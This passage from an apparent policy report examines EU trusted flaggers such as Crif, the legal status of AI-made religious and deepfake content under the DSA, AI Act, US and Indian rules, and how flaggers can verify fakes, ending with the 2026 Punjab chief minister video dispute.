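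These positions are relevant to Crif's flagging because it connects hostility to Israel with antisemitism. Its *Contribution du Conseil représentatif des institutions juives de France* (2025), submitted to France's national human rights commission, describes hatred of Israel as a central driver of antisemitic violence and notes that a quarter of the antisemitic acts recorded in 2025 explicitly mentioned Palestine. Crif also wants every sector of society to recognise the working definition of antisemitism drawn up by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. Under this definition, criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic, but one of its examples of antisemitism is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. The definition is not part of French criminal law, so a post that matches this example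 may well be lawful.

French politicians disagree about where that line should run. The Yadan bill, named after the member of parliament who proposed it, would have punished some speech about Israel as a form of antisemitism. More than 700,000 people signed a petition against it, and the Conseil d'État warned of risks to free expression. The Assemblée nationale rejected the bill, but in June 2026 the government announced another that includes several of its provisions. A change in the law would also change which posts Crif can report as illegal.

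This account of the bill comes from Antoine Geli of the European Centre for Law and Justice, a conservative Christian advocacy group. In *The Architecture of Growing Control Over Digital Freedom of Expression* (2026), he also objects to trusted flaggers that "pursue a political agenda", though he does not name Crif or any other organisation. He accepts trusted flaggers that protect children or animals, but argues that a political organisation will tend to report only its opponents.

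Selective reporting would be hard to detect. Suppose a flagger reports 100 illegal posts by its opponents and ignores equally illegal posts by its allies. Platforms would rightly remove all 100, so the flagger would have a perfect removal rate and nothing in its annual report would look unusual. The DSA requires flaggers to work "objectively", but to check this a regulator would need to see the posts, including some that the flagger chose not to report.

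Crif may reasonably concentrate on antisemitism, just as an anti-piracy firm concentrates on piracy. The fair question is whether it reports antisemitism from the far right, the far left and Islamists alike. Its published research at least covers more than one of these groups. A survey of school pupils that Crif commissioned with the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank, found that 75% of those who sympathised with a far-right party and 70% of those who sympathised with a far-left party held at least one antisemitic prejudice.

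Geli does not name Crif, so it had no specific charge to answer. Taïeb had already partly answered his objection when she told the inquiry that Crif reports only content that breaks the law or a platform's rules, and Crif's submission to the human rights commission says that it tries to prevent the political exploitation of antisemitism. Neither statement rules out bias in what Crif chooses to report, but Geli cites no lawful post that a platform removed at a flagger's request, so his objection is plausible but unproven. It applies most strongly to the reports Crif bases on platforms' rules, because those rules can forbid lawful posts and no regulator checks how voluntary partners apply them.

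### The platforms' own partners

Crif's ten years as a platform partner reflect how organisations typically gained priority before the DSA. The Commission's study found 47 voluntary schemes, and Radel-Cormann reports that members were often chosen for their reputation, which favours organisations that platforms already know. A rejected applicant for trusted flagger status can go to court, as La Team Moore did in France, but a community group never invited into a voluntary scheme has no decision to challenge.

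The schemes most often cover intellectual property, cyber violence, the protection of minors and violence against women. Google and Meta accept organisations with expertise in any of their policy areas. Platforms rarely publish their partners' names, so most of what outsiders know comes from the partners themselves. The table gives the latest date for which there is good evidence that each programme was running.

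| Programme | Known Jewish or anti-racist partners | Running as of |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube Priority Flagger Program (Google) | Crif, Licra | May 2026 |
| Meta Trusted Partner Programme | Crif, Licra | May 2026 |
| Snapchat Trusted Flagger Program | None confirmed | May 2026 |
| TikTok's partner channel | Crif | June 2025 |
| X's partner arrangement | Crif, and Licra when X was still Twitter | June 2025 |

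The dates for YouTube, Meta and Snapchat come from the European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026), and those for TikTok and X from Taïeb's testimony. The French gaming site JeuxVideo.com also has a scheme. The Commission says that such voluntary cooperation may continue alongside the legal status.

Partners tend to use the priority channel after an ordinary report has failed. In one monitoring round, Licra sent 39 reports of hateful posts and used its priority status for only four, two on Instagram and one each on Twitter and YouTube, all of which it had first reported as an ordinary user. CEJI, a Jewish organisation that monitored platforms in Belgium under the same EU grant, describes the same pattern in its *Fact sheet No. 4*. Posts that platforms had left up were reported through "trusted flagger" channels, and some then came down.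 The fact sheet also says that YouTube and X did not notify people about the content they had reported, so an ordinary user may not know that a report has failed.

Platforms also learn from these organisations about problems they have missed. Snapchat's public affairs manager, Sarah Bouchahoua, told the French inquiry that the company relied mainly on alerts from associations about what was happening on Snapchat and elsewhere. A community without such contacts may find it harder to warn a platform about a new slur or a new kind of fake.

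### Who is missing

The spring list includes no Muslim, Sikh or Hindu organisation in any area. It also has no Christian body that reports hatred of Christians. Meter protects children, and the Caritas helpline serves young people of any background. Regulators have approved more trusted flaggers since then, and one of them may have begun to fill the gap.

The Commission publishes awards of trusted flagger status, but Article 22 does not require anyone to publish refusals, so an organisation's absence from the Commission's list does not show that a regulator rejected it. The refusal that reached the Conseil d'État concerned La Team Moore, which has no religious character. There is no public sign that a Muslim, Christian or Sikh body has applied and been refused.

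Many organisations may not want the job. Tech Policy Press' *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers* asks whether the DSA offers enough incentives to take it on, and warns that flaggers can become targets of political attacks, especially around elections. In the United States, people who study online misinformation have faced lawsuits that use up their time and money. A small Muslim association that reported anti-Muslim posts could expect similar hostility, with fewer staff to deal with it.

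In December 2020 the French government dissolved the Collective Against Islamophobia in France, the country's best-known association recording anti-Muslim incidents, after accusing it of links to radical Islamism. The Conseil d'État upheld the decision the following year. The dissolution removed an obvious candidate for a flagging role.

The selection process may also reinforce the imbalance. If platforms choose partners by reputation, established organisations build the record of notices that regulators later reward. Crif had ten years of that experience when it became a trusted flagger, while a mosque federation that no platform had invited would have had to build its record through ordinary notices.

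France is the clearest example. When it had seven trusted flaggers, the government described Crif as the one for online hate in a written answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale. By the time Arcom named its ninth flagger in May 2026, Licra had joined, and both organisations devoted to hate speech had antisemitism at the centre of their work. There are good reasons for that focus. Crif reported in its submission an average of 111 antisemitic acts a month in France in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 45 a month between 2012 and 2022. But a Muslim woman who finds a threatening deepfake of herself on TikTok may want help from people who know her community, and no French flagger represents it.

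She could still turn to a general body such as Licra, which covers racism of every kind. In Belgium, CSA's *Attribution au Centre interfédéral pour l'égalité des chances et la lutte contre* (2025) gave the status to Unia, a public equality body that deals with racism and discrimination against any group. Jewish organisations also deal with hate against other groups. According to CEJI's *Fact sheet No. 5*, of 372 cases of online hate that CEJI had recorded, 28% were antisemitic, 19% Islamophobic and 8% anti-Arab, even though CEJI had concentrated on antisemitic content in the project's first two months.

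General bodies can therefore cover much of the gap if their staff understand the languages and insults involved. They can do less to build trust. French Muslims who know Crif for its position on Palestine may doubt that platforms treat Muslims and Jews alike, even if every notice Crif sends is accurate. A community without its own flagger may also lack an ally when platforms wrongly remove its posts, such as a mosque's genuine sermons.

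Arcom invites federations to apply on behalf of their members. Crif fits this model, and a federation of mosques or Sikh temples could use it too.

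## Which AI-made content may a flagger report?

A federation of mosques with trusted flagger status could use the legal priority channel only to report illegal content. No EU law makes an image, voice or text illegal merely because of how somebody produced it. To report an AI-made video, the federation would have to point to a law that the video breaks, as it would for a video shot on a phone.

Platform partners can report a wider range of content because their reports can rest on a platform's own rules. YouTube, TikTok and Meta all tell users to disclose realistic AI-made video, so an undisclosed fake can be a sound reason for a report in the voluntary channel even if it would be a doubtful one in the legal channel.

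### What the law counts as illegal

Article 3(h) of the DSA, in the text printed by the Council of the EU, defines illegal content as information that "in itself or in relation to an activity" does not comply with EU law or the law of any member state. The national law must comply with EU law but can cover any subject. The DSA creates no speech offences of its own and, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Illegal content*, leaves other laws to define what is illegal.

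Content can be illegal in itself, like a child abuse image, or because of the activity behind it, like an advert selling a bogus medicine. *Recital 12* of the DSA's explanatory text, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, also lists hate speech, online stalking and the unlawful sharing of private images. It adds that an eyewitness video of a crime is not illegal merely because it shows an illegal act. By the same logic, an AI-made clip of a burning church is not illegal merely because it shows arson.

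Seven kinds of AI-made content show where the line falls:

| AI-made content | Legal status in the EU | Usual platform rules |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic child abuse images | Illegal everywhere | Banned |
| Sexual deepfake of a real adult | Generally unlawful under data protection law; a specific crime in some states | Banned |
| Fake cleric selling a medicine | Illegal everywhere | Banned as a scam |
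| Incitement to hatred or violence against a minority | Illegal everywhere, but thresholds differ | Banned |
| Unlabelled fake sermon with harmless words | Illegal in some states | Allowed only with an AI label |
| Satire of a prophet | Possibly an offence in a few states | Usually allowed |
| Respectful depiction that a faith forbids | Legal | Usually allowed, with a label if realistic |

The 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse covers "realistic images" of a child, so a flagger does not have to show that the image depicts a real child. Coverage of drawings and stylised images is less certain because national laws differ. The DSA lets people report this material without giving a name or email address.

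A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes without the consent of the person shown, where this is likely to cause serious harm. States have until June 2027 to comply. France and Italy already have specific offences. Elsewhere, a flagger may have to cite data protection or privacy law, which protects the person shown, but the rule a reviewer should apply is less obvious.

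The fake bishop selling heart medicine is the easiest of the religious cases. EU consumer law bans traders from falsely claiming that a product cures an illness, so a notice could succeed without anyone checking whether the bishop was real.

Incitement is also illegal throughout the EU. A 2008 framework decision requires states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, religion or origin, among other things. It lets them limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. A fake does not meet that standard just because it is false and unflattering. For example, a fake clip of an imam announcing that the local school will stop serving pork may stir up resentment against Muslims, but a reviewer could reasonably decide that it does not incite hatred. Many of the fakes that worry minorities will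 be like this.

A fake sermon is a harder case, such as a realistic video in which a real priest says something harmless that the priest never said. Since 2024, French criminal law has punished publishing an AI-made representation of a person's image or words without their consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or the publisher states it. Italy's 2025 offence requires unjust harm to the person shown, so it might not cover a harmless sermon. In other states the priest might rely on defamation, image rights or data protection, depending on the words and the context. If the priest in the video does not exist, the video may not infringe anyone's rights.

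An EU flagger has no legal ground to report a respectful depiction that breaks a religious rule, such as the AI-made images of Sikh Gurus that Sikh bodies in India have objected to. There may be legal ground to report satire, because some states still punish insults to religion.

### Can a religious body report blasphemy?

Content that insults religion can be illegal, on paper, in some European countries. Austria punishes people who publicly disparage or mock a doctrine or object of veneration of a church or religious society in the country, in a way likely to cause justified indignation. The maximum sentence is six months in prison. Germany's offence applies only if the insult could disturb the public peace. Poland punishes public insults to objects of worship that offend religious feelings. Finland still criminalises public blasphemy against God, and Italy fines people for it.

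These laws cover different acts. Denmark abolished its blasphemy offence in 2017, then in 2023 banned the improper treatment of religious scripture in public. The ban applies to acts done to a book or an object resembling one, so it may not cover a clip of a burning Quran made entirely with AI. Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters, has repealed its blasphemy offence.

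Article 3(h) defines illegal content to include content that breaks national law, so an Austrian trusted flagger with "illegal speech" among its areas could cite the Austrian offence in a notice about an AI-made cartoon of Muhammad. But the national law has to comply with EU law, including the right to freedom of expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter protects that right at least as much as the European Convention on Human Rights does, so the case law of the European Court of Human Rights affects whether a religious insult is illegal content.

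In 1985 the Catholic diocese of Innsbruck asked a prosecutor to act against an arts cinema, much as a flagger might report content. The cinema planned to show *Das Liebeskonzil*, a satirical film that mocks God, Jesus and Mary. The Austrian courts seized the film and later ordered its forfeiture. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the seizure and forfeiture by six votes to three, giving weight to the religious feelings of the Tyrol's largely Catholic population.

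The court has not abandoned that approach. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), it accepted a fine of 480 euros for a woman who had suggested in seminars that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies. The Austrian courts had weighed her rights against those of Muslims and explained their decision in detail.

Other rulings went against the state. In *Sekmadienis Ltd. v. Lithuania* (2018), the Strasbourg court found that the authorities had violated a clothing company's freedom of expression by fining it for offending public morals with advertisements that showed figures resembling Jesus and Mary. The court noted that they had consulted the Catholic bishops' conference but no other religious group, and it rejected the idea that a minority's rights should depend on the majority's approval. In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), it ruled for a pop singer whom Polish courts had fined for saying that the Bible's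 authors had been drinking wine and smoking herbs, because those courts had not shown that the remark could stir up or justify violence, hatred or intolerance.

Together these rulings let states keep religious-insult offences but require their courts to weigh the context before punishing anyone. They do not oblige a state to ban satire or a platform to remove it. A platform reviewer cannot weigh that context from a short notice, so even in Austria a notice about an AI-made cartoon of a prophet will rarely show illegality plainly enough to make the platform liable. A platform that rejects such a notice therefore runs little legal risk.

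The risk remains that a platform will comply anyway. The Strasbourg cases concern punishments that national courts imposed after hearing the defendant. If a platform removes satire because a trusted flagger cites an Austrian offence, nobody has weighed the satirist's rights beforehand, and the satirist has to appeal. The Commission's draft reporting template would at least let a regulator spot a run of blasphemy notices.

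Another question is where reported content would be removed. In *To Define Is Just to Define* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Franziska Mauritz discusses how the English definition of illegal content changed during the DSA negotiations, from the law of "a" member state to the law of "any" member state. Read literally, this could make a post illegal across the EU as soon as it broke the strictest national law. Mauritz gives the example of a French user's comment about a German user that is lawful in France, Germany and Ireland but defamatory in Hungary. Applying Hungarian law to it would be absurd. Mauritz argues that the definition does not decide which country's law applies, and that the existing rules on cross-border disputes still do.

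This reading seems right, because the DSA expressly leaves those rules unchanged. An Austrian offence might then justify blocking a cartoon in Austria but not in France. The DSA explicitly limits the territorial reach of removal orders to what is strictly necessary, but it sets no such explicit limit for notices, so a platform could find it simpler to delete the cartoon everywhere. If the platform restricts the cartoon only in some countries, it should name them in its statement of reasons.

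### What Article 50 of the AI Act adds

A flagger who cannot find an offence in an AI-made video might try to report it for lacking a label. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, sets separate rules for companies that supply AI systems and people who use them.

Suppliers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must put a machine-readable mark on the output, so that software can recognise it as artificial. Professional users, whom the Act calls deployers, must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake, in a way people can see or hear without special tools. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

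These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, reports that generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period is now over. Breaches can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The labelling duty has large gaps. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give an individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media as an example of exempt personal use. A parishioner who posts a fake sermon as a joke therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it. A platform that only hosts the video is not a deployer either, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve any marks and labels. The scammer with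 the fake bishop probably is a deployer, even if based outside the EU, but is unlikely to disclose that the bishop is fake.

The Commission reads "deepfake" broadly enough to cover people who do not exist, as long as such a person could plausibly exist or have existed. A photorealistic film of a historical preacher addressing a crowd could therefore qualify. A scene of a person flying unaided would not, because it defies the laws of nature and misleads nobody, and neither would an AI-made cartoon of an existing historical picture. Obviously satirical deepfakes still need disclosure, but in a form that does not spoil the work. The Commission does not apply this lighter rule to a realistic AI-made video of Holocaust scenes shared on public social media, which a professional publisher would have to label in the ordinary way.

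A trusted flagger could arguably report a company's deepfake solely because it lacks a label. The company has breached EU law by publishing the video without one, and Article 3(h) covers information that does not comply with EU law, whatever that law's subject.

The argument against is stronger. Article 50 places the duty on the person who used the AI system, and an outsider often cannot tell whether that person acted professionally. The obvious remedy is also to label the video rather than remove it. Most importantly, recital 136 of the AI Act states that the labelling requirement should not influence a platform's decision on whether content is illegal under the DSA. A recital does not bind a court, but this one addresses the exact question. A missing label alone is therefore a weak ground for a notice, though it may support a claim of fraud or deception. Adding a label does not make illegal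 content lawful. The Commission says Article 50 does not permit deepfakes that other laws forbid, such as child abuse images or misleading adverts.

France is an exception, because its criminal law makes non-disclosure part of the offence. A French flagger could report an unlabelled fake of a real priest under the criminal code rather than the AI Act. In other countries, a diocese that suspects a breach of Article 50 of the AI Act can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, without any special status.

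A flagger can also ask the platform to label the content. The DSA lists prominent marking of deepfakes, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software, among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks. But the platform has no legal duty to give priority to a request for a label, because it is not a notice of illegal content.

### The American and Indian alternatives

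Neither the United States nor India makes removal depend on a trusted flagger. Both set deadlines in hours, but different people can start the clock:

| Rule | Who starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: DSA notice | Anyone; trusted flaggers get priority | No fixed number of hours |
| US: Take It Down Act | The person shown, or someone acting for them | 48 hours |
| India: removal order | A court or government authority | 3 hours |
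| India: complaint about intimate images or impersonation | The person affected, or someone acting for them | 2 hours |

The US law treats real and AI-made intimate images alike, so the victim does not have to prove which kind an image is. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platforms' duties on 19 May 2026. Platforms must also remove known identical copies, which a DSA notice does not require. According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, the penalty is $53,088 per violation.

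A church or mosque could help a member file a request if the member authorised it, but could not file one on its own initiative. This protects victims who do not want an organisation to handle their images, and stops outsiders from using the law against speech that merely offends them. The safeguard is incomplete, because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, and gives uploaders no way to contest a request. With a 48-hour deadline and a large fine for inaction, a cautious platform will tend to remove the material first. The law would not help the bishop in the medicine advert, because nobody in that video is undressed.

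India's rules are much broader. The amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 state that the existing rules on unlawful information also apply to synthetic content, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). They also cut the time for obeying an official removal demand from 36 hours to three. The shorter deadlines apply to all content, not just AI-made posts, according to the press explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026).

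Unlike the EU, India makes platforms responsible for labels. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*, large platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and ensure that synthetic content is clearly labelled. The German broadcaster DW reports that the labels must be permanent.

A religious body in India cannot trigger the three-hour deadline itself, but it can ask an official to do so, and officials can send demands through a government portal called Sahyog. Its complaint may also have a firmer legal basis than it would in most of Europe. According to DW, authorities can order the removal of content that is illegal under any Indian law. Indian criminal law punishes deliberate and malicious acts intended to outrage religious feelings. A respectful depiction should not be an offence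 because it lacks that intent, but three hours gives a platform little time to check whether an official has interpreted the law correctly.

An Indian bishop who found a fake video like the one in the medicine advert could take the simpler route of complaining of impersonation. The platform would then have two hours to act, whether or not the video was selling anything. But a preacher who regrets a genuine sermon could make the same complaint, and two hours may not be enough for a reviewer to confirm whether a recording is fake.

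## How can a flagger tell that content is AI-made?

Often a flagger does not need to know whether AI made the content. A notice about the bishop's heart-medicine advert can rely on consumer law, and a call to burn down a mosque is incitement even if a chatbot wrote it. Proof matters when the complaint is that the content is fake, as when someone invents a sermon or makes a politician appear to desecrate a sacred image. The flagger can then look for marks that the generator left in the file, run detection software, consult forensic experts, or ask the person or institution shown.

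### Marks inside the file

Google and OpenAI build an invisible pattern, or watermark, into images their models generate, and fact-checkers can use software to look for it. Fact-checkers did this after a glacier collapsed on the Nepal–Tibet border on 26 August 2026 and caused a devastating flood. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, checked a pair of pictures said to show a Nepalese town before and after the flood. OpenAI's Verify tool found the SynthID watermark, a Google technology, in both, so even the "before" picture was fake. According to Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online*, the same kind of watermark showed that Google AI had generated a video of a wave sweeping away houses and cars.

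A watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool produced the file. A missing watermark means little, because a forger can choose a generator that adds none. A watermark also doesn't prove that the event never happened. Sam Gregory, who led the human rights group WITNESS until autumn 2026, explains in WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) that people sometimes use AI to make a genuine image clearer, and others then use the detection result to dismiss the whole event. A flagger who finds a watermark in a photo of a vandalised synagogue should still ask the synagogue whether the damage is real.

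Provenance metadata gives more detail. Under the C2PA standard, a file carries a record of how it was made and edited, which Gregory compares to a recipe. The record can show that a picture came from a camera, that someone altered part of it with AI, or both. But the metadata is often lost before the file reaches the flagger. In June 2025 WITNESS's experts examined a clip of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran. It turned out to be a recording of CCTV footage playing on a monitor, so it no longer carried the original file's metadata. EU law now requires AI generators to mark their output, which should make such evidence more common, though scammers have no reason to use a generator that complies.

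### Detection software

If content carries no mark, a flagger can use a detector, which is software that learns from examples of real and synthetic media to estimate whether a new file is synthetic. Gregory estimates that detectors are about 85–90% accurate even in the best circumstances, with high-quality files in English, Spanish or another major language. This figure is an experienced practitioner's estimate, not a test result.

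Accuracy is probably lower on the material that flaggers receive. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, a 2025 brief, reports that some of the most advanced tools failed to give a reliable result in 36% of the cases it covers. This figure reflects hard cases rather than ordinary posts, because people send WITNESS clips that they could not resolve themselves. The brief does not give the total number of cases.

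Compression is a major reason detectors fail. Platforms and messaging apps shrink uploaded files, and each copy loses some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) gives as its easy case a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who speaks straight to the camera with clear sound. A video that supposedly showed the Philippine president snorting cocaine was of such poor quality that detectors were useless. Loud music hid important clues in a recording attributed to Georgia's president. A sermon filmed from the back pew while a hymn plays, then forwarded on WhatsApp, would have most of these problems.

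Wojciak and anlen (2025) report in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that detection tools were less accurate on recordings in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because the training data lacked those languages and dialects. Experts who did not speak the language could not spot the tools' mistakes. The experts had similar concerns about a compressed video of a former president of Ghana, because compression combined with darker skin can mislead a detector. Religious minorities are often linguistic or ethnic minorities too, so the tools may work worst for the communities that most need help.

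Many detectors also analyse faces, so they are of little use for a clip of a burning church. And they can mistake ordinary editing for AI. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video as AI-made because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it. The video was part of a legal case against protesters. A flagger that blurs victims' faces before passing on a video could cause the same mistake, so it should keep the original.

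### When most alarms are false

Even a tool that is right 90% of the time can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of AI-made clips and 90% of real ones, and a flagger runs it on 1,000 clips. How far to trust an alarm depends on how many of the 1,000 are AI-made:

| AI-made clips in 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
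| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

In the last row, 950 clips are real, and the tool wrongly flags a tenth of them, or 95, which is more than the 45 fakes it catches. If *p* is the share of clips that are AI-made, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). If compression cut the tool's accuracy to 80%, only 17% of the alarms in the last row would be correct.

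According to Agência Brasil's *A study shows growth in AI use for political content* (2026), AI-made fakes accounted for 4.6% of the checks that the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa carried out in 2024 and 25% in 2025. If a tool that correctly classifies 90% of fakes and 90% of other content had been used on the same material, about 30% of the items it flagged would have been fakes in 2024 and 75% in 2025. But fact-checkers choose claims that already look suspicious. A church that scanned every video mentioning its bishop would probably find a smaller share of fakes, so its alarms would be less reliable.

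False alarms could put a trusted flagger's status at risk. A flagger that turned every alarm in the last row into a notice would send 95 wrong notices for every 45 right ones, and a platform would soon have grounds to complain to the regulator. The people who posted the 95 genuine clips might lose them. The software is better for sorting clips than for proving that they are fake. In the last row it misses only five fakes among the 860 clips it passes, so a small team could set those 860 aside and look closely at the other 140.

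A second tool helps if it makes different mistakes. If its errors were independent of the first tool's, running it on the 140 flagged clips would leave about 50 flagged by both, of which 81% would be fake. Real tools' errors are not that independent, because heavy compression can cause errors in all of them. For a clip about the cause of the Nepal flood, VERA Files' *Fact check* relied on India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which ran five detectors. All five classified the clip as AI-generated, and the unit's staff also examined it by eye.

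### WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Few religious or community bodies could afford a forensic laboratory. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, set up in March 2023, takes suspicious clips from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders and passes them to specialists in media forensics and deepfake detection. WITNESS then explains the specialists' findings in plain language, including what the tools could not establish. A religious organisation would most likely reach the force through a fact-checker or human rights group.

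During the pilot, about 40 research and commercial experts analysed dozens of clips, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Audio made up 64% of the cases in WITNESS's 2025 brief, video 31% and images 5%. Of these cases, 30% came from Africa, 28% each from Asia and Europe, and the rest from Latin America. In September 2026, WITNESS announced its first regional version of the force, for Brazil's October elections.

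The experts went beyond detection software in a third of cases. They studied metadata, traced related accounts or examined the content themselves. One team generated an AI version of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure's voice and compared it with a recording that supposedly captured him discussing his influence over the media. In another Bolivian case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied speech rhythms and grammar and helped confirm that a disputed recording of the former president Evo Morales was genuine.

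Voice comparison needs authentic samples, which can be hard to find for people who rarely appear online. A diocese or mosque that keeps recordings of its clergy's sermons could supply them, and this may be the most useful technical help it can offer. Experts also need to know how the person normally speaks, including their dialect and favourite expressions, which members of the congregation can describe.

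WITNESS told Meta's Oversight Board in May 2026 that about a third of the cases the force has analysed involved authentic media that somebody had falsely labelled as AI-generated. The force receives mainly disputed, high-stakes clips, so the share among everyday complaints could be quite different. Still, this figure should make a flagger cautious about any complaint that consists only of the words "it's AI". Wojciak and anlen add that proving a recording genuine is far harder than proving it fake, because it takes deeper analysis and local knowledge.

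A clip can be false even if it was not made with AI. Climate Fact Checks' *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* found that most of the false Nepal flood clips it reviewed did not come from AI. A common trick is to caption real footage of one event as if it showed another. A flagger therefore has to establish what a clip shows, when and where it was recorded, and who appears in it, as well as how it was made.

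### Can an institution vouch for its own clergy?

Religious institutions are well placed to find out whether their clergy really said or endorsed what a clip shows. When fake ointment adverts showing Cardinal António Marto and Bishop José Ornelas appeared in June 2024, the Portuguese diocese of Leiria-Fátima filed a complaint and asked people to report the clips to the authorities. The diocese was in a position to ask both men whether they had endorsed the product, which no detector can do. A flagger could check a suspected fake papal sermon the same way.

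When Egypt's Dar al-Ifta warned that month about the fake Grand Mufti, it also warned about fake videos of the minister of religious endowments. The minister belongs to a different institution, so Dar al-Ifta would have had to ask whether those videos were real. The OECD reports that the authorities were pursuing legal action against the people behind the videos.

These cases support the claim that religious bodies can expose fakes of their own clergy, but they only show that an institution can quickly and credibly deny an absurd advert. They are easy tests, because a cardinal selling ointment is implausible and neither institution had anything to gain by lying. The OECD's summaries do not mention independent forensic tests, or how long the fakes had circulated before the warnings.

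An institution's denial is weaker evidence that a recording is fake when the recording embarrasses the institution. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* describes three cases that Gregory presented. In one, a politician dismissed damaging recordings as AI-made, but they were real. In another, a recording in which a politician appeared to call a voter gullible and encourage lying to them also proved real. In the third, a military leader seemed to call for bombing civilians in a walkie-talkie conversation, and the experts could not determine whether the recording was real.

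A bishop has the same motive as a politician to lie about a leaked conversation. When a recording surfaced in which the Georgian archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili appeared to withdraw support for protests, fact-checkers asked the force whether the voice was AI-generated and whether it was the archimandrite's. The second question mattered because a test for AI would not catch a human impersonator. Wojciak and anlen do not report what the experts concluded. A church could help in such cases by supplying voice samples, but it would have an interest in the answer.

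A flagger should treat an institution's denial as a claim to check, and ask for evidence that outsiders can verify. A statement that the bishop never said the words in a clip is a start, but the full recording of the service, or proof that the bishop was in hospital that day, is much better. A platform should also consider what the institution stands to lose if the clip is genuine.

### The Punjab video

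In June 2026 a dispute in the Indian state of Punjab tested all these kinds of evidence except watermarks. A viral video appeared to show the chief minister, Bhagwant Mann, sprinkling alcohol on portraits of the Sikh gurus. Mann is a Sikh, and his Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) governs the state.

On 15 June the Akal Takht, the highest temporal seat of the Sikhs, judged the video genuine. Its head, Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, called the video "neither AI-generated nor doctored" and cited forensic analysis by two recognised laboratories, according to IANS's *Akal Takht declares Punjab CM guilty of 'religious misconduct'* (2026). Five high priests unanimously declared Mann a betrayer of the Guru and an opponent of the Sikh community, and told Sikhs to shun him.

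The Akal Takht was already in conflict with Mann's government over a new state law on sacrilege. Sikh bodies objected to parts of the law, and in the same announcement the Akal Takht summoned every Sikh legislator to answer for it. The conflict gave the Akal Takht a reason to believe the worst of Mann, but it does not make the laboratories' findings wrong.

Mann called the video AI-generated, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *'Chief Minister Bhagwant Mann anti-Sikh', declares Akal Takht following sacrilege video row* (2026). The next day he argued instead that the man in it matched neither his height nor his build. On 18 June Harpal Cheema, a minister in his government, presented reports from two other laboratories, which he said the Indian government recognised. In IANS's *Technical analysis established individual seen in video not CM Mann* (2026), Cheema says the laboratories examined 1,191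 frames and compared the man's face, posture and build with Mann's. They estimated the man's height at about five feet ten inches. Mann is five feet eight, and a two-inch difference is small for an estimate made from a video.

The Akal Takht's tests, as Gargaj described them, checked whether somebody had generated or altered the video, while the AAP's tests checked whether the man in it was Mann. Both sets of results could be right if the video was an unaltered recording of an impersonator.

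The state leader of the rival Congress party questioned how the AAP had obtained a forensic report within 24 hours, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਵੱਡੀ ਖ਼ਬਰ* (2026). On 23 June police in Gurugram, in the neighbouring state of Haryana, arrested two men for allegedly fabricating a forensic report on the video. A forensic expert, Jaspreet Singh, had complained that two senior Punjab police officers offered him a million rupees for a favourable report. Singh said he brought in the two men and that they revised their drafts on a Punjab police officer's WhatsApp instructions until the officials were satisfied.

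Much of the rest comes from Mann's political opponents. According to IANS's *Bhagwant Mann video row* (2026), a spokesman for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India and Haryana, said Singh had warned the officials that the video's quality was too poor to prove scientifically that it was a deepfake. The spokesman also said the reports the AAP had shown the public named laboratories that did not physically exist. A Punjab minister dismissed the allegations. An arrest does not prove guilt, but if Singh's account is true, the AAP's reports are worthless as evidence. That would still not prove that Mann was the man in the video.

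The BJP called on Mann to send the video to a central government laboratory. Instead, on 25 June, Mann gave reporters a new, more specific explanation. IANS's *Punjab CM Mann lays evidence to expose fake video row* (2026) reports his claim that a man living in Canada, whom he named, wore a mask of Mann's face and made the video in a Canadian hotel. Mann said he had not visited Canada since 2016 and that the man in the video lacked the scar from his neck surgery. He promised to put the evidence before the Akal Takht.

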